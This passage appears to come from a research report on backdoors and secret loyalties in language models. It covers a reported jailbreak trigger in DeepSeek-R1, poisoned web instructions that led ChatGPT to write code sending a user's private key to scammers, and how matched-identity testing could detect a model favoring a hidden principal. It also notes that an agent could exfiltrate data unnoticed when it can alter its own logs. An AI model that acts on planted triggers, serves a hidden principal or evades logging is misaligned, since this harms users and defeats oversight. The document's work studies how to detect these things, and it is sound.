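
### A jailbreak collection that may have become a trigger

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that in January 2025, a prompt mentioning Pliny and Pliny's published jailbreaks led DeepSeek-R1 to drop its safety restrictions. Pliny, a pseudonymous security researcher, had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. R1 had no internet connection, so it could not look them up. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and that the model had learned the jailbreaks from it.

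Banerjee and Aarne cite this as a successful backdoor attack "in the wild", but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. Figueroa and Pliny inferred the cause from the model's behavior and did not inspect the training data. They give no success rate, and they do not report trying the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the prompt was an ordinary jailbreak that would have worked even if the model had not been trained on the repository.

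Their explanation is still plausible. Pliny is well known, other sites copy the jailbreaks, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. But the post shows only that Pliny published jailbreaks, not that Pliny placed text to poison a particular model. Even if the text did create a trigger, it works for anyone who types it and serves no principal.

### Scam addresses in generated code

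In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on the trading platform pump.fun. The platform had no official programming interface, and scammers had published instructions for fake ones on GitHub and other sites that developers trust. ChatGPT's script sent the private key to the user's wallet to one of the scammers' addresses. Within 30 minutes of running the script, the user had lost about $2,500.

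In *Scam2Prompt* (2025), first titled *Poisoned at Scale*, Chen, Saba and colleagues studied how common this is. They took 28,570 pages from databases of known scam sites and had language models write programming requests that each page might seem to answer. Four production models then wrote the code, and three detection services checked the web addresses in it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. Because the requests came from scam pages, the rate in everyday programming is probably lower.

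In a harder test, Chen and colleagues selected 1,377 requests that had produced a malicious address in all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. The share that produced a malicious address ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek's chat model. Gemini's rate was low partly because it refused 40% of the requests. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site themselves, but this does not explain the results, since the corresponding rates for the other requests were 14% and 49%. Chen and colleagues emphasize that the figures measure vulnerability under stress and are not estimates for normal use.

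For the scammers, the effect resembles a backdoor with a semantic trigger, because a request for a certain service makes the model give their address. They clearly intended to steal, and Chen and colleagues think they spread their instructions widely so that developers and AI systems would find them. But nobody has shown that they meant to influence a model's training. The model also has no loyalty to them, since it repeats a false address the same way it repeats correct ones.

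This audit could cover about a million programs because software could check them against existing lists of scam addresses. The best of the three general safety filters that Chen and colleagues tried flagged only 8% of the malicious programs. Nobody has a list comparable to the scam-address lists for slanted political answers, so a tester would have to judge them one by one or compare them with other answers.

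### Whether anyone planted these behaviors

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted secret loyalty in a deployed model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives Grok 4 as its only deployed example and leaves open whether the behavior was deliberate. Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first "model organisms" of narrow secret loyalty, meaning models that researchers give a flaw to study it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, from August 2026, lists seven families of models with latent behaviors of this general kind, all implanted by researchers.

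Ordinary training can also produce conditional behaviors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews work on "natural backdoors", inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has poisoned. Researchers have found them in both general models and code models. Collecting more answers of the same kind would therefore not settle whether somebody planted a behavior or it was a side effect of ordinary training.

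To prove intent, an investigator would need the poisoned training data, a record of who changed what, or a confession. xAI could trace the instruction about Musk and Trump to one employee because it was an edit to a text file. A developer can trace a change in training data only if it keeps a reliable record, and Davidson suspected that leading developers did not keep one.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because the behaviors reported so far were easier to find. Grok's searches were visible to every user. CrowdStrike could guess which subjects to try, and it acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. The scam victim noticed the missing money. If a model slanted an answer only after receiving a password, nobody would have a similar reason to look. Even an agent that acts openly on a trigger, such as by sending data to an outside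 address, may go unnoticed unless someone logs its actions where the agent can't alter them.

### Asking the same question under different names

Testers can look for person-specific behavior more systematically with matched-identity testing, which means asking the same question under different names or accounts and comparing the answers. CrowdStrike did something similar when it kept the task the same and changed the customer.

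The largest published example concerns users' names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether OpenAI's models treat users differently when their names suggest a different gender or race. The method works as follows for gender:

1. The researchers take the first message of a real conversation and generate answers to it for a user with a typically female name and a user with a typically male one.
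2. A judge model sees both answers without knowing which user received which. It decides whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would.
3. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, in case the order affects its choice.
4. The researchers subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

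The subtraction removes random variation. Suppose a user asks for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero.

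Eloundou and colleagues had to hide the users' names from the judge. When they showed it which user had received which answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names. A judge used to detect favoritism toward a suspected principal could make the same error.

On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for the oldest model. The judge's ratings agreed well with human ratings for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well for race (as low as 0.34 in one comparison).

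These tests compare averages over groups of names, so they would almost certainly miss a model that favors one person. To find such a person, a tester has to compare individuals. Suppose a model gives an improperly helpful answer 5% of the time to most users and at a higher rate p to its principal. The number of answers needed for each identity is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + 0.05 · 0.95] / (p − 0.05)²

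where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rate for the principal | Answers per identity | Answers for 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 120,000 |
| 20% | 72 | 720,000 |
| 10% | 430 | 4.3 million |
| 6% | 8,100 | 81 million |

If each answer costs one cent, including judging, 4.3 million answers would cost $43,000. A developer and some outside auditors could easily afford that. The tester would also have to recheck about 500 false alarms, since 5% of 10,000 innocent identities would fail the test by chance. If the tester uses all the other identities as a shared baseline instead of comparing identities in pairs, about 185 answers per identity are enough to detect the 10% rate. Testing only a short list of plausible principals takes far fewer answers, about 11,000 for 25 names even without a shared baseline.

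All these figures assume that the tester asks questions that bring out the favoritism and that the model accepts the false identity. A tester can easily type a name into a message or a user profile, but other signals are harder to reproduce:

- **Account data:** a model can respond to an email address, employer or payment record only if the developer's software includes it in the model's input. Outsiders usually can't see whether it does, and they can't create an account that belongs to someone else.
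- **Memory:** ChatGPT can store facts from earlier conversations, and at the time of the study it had the user's name in about 15% of chats. Rates of harmful stereotypes were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from a profile the user had written, so a test that uses only profiles may underestimate an effect.
- **Writing style:** Eloundou and colleagues changed the name but kept the message the same, and they note that this misses differences in how people write and what they ask about. A tester can imitate a public figure's published prose but may not know how that person writes to a chatbot.

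Longer conversations are also difficult to match. Eloundou and colleagues used only first messages, because once the model's first answer changes, the user's real replies may no longer make sense. Testing for a loyalty that emerges only after several exchanges would require simulated users, and the tester would have to make sure that the simulations differed only in identity. A developer can include account data and stored memories in an internal test, but an outside auditor has to ask the developer for them.
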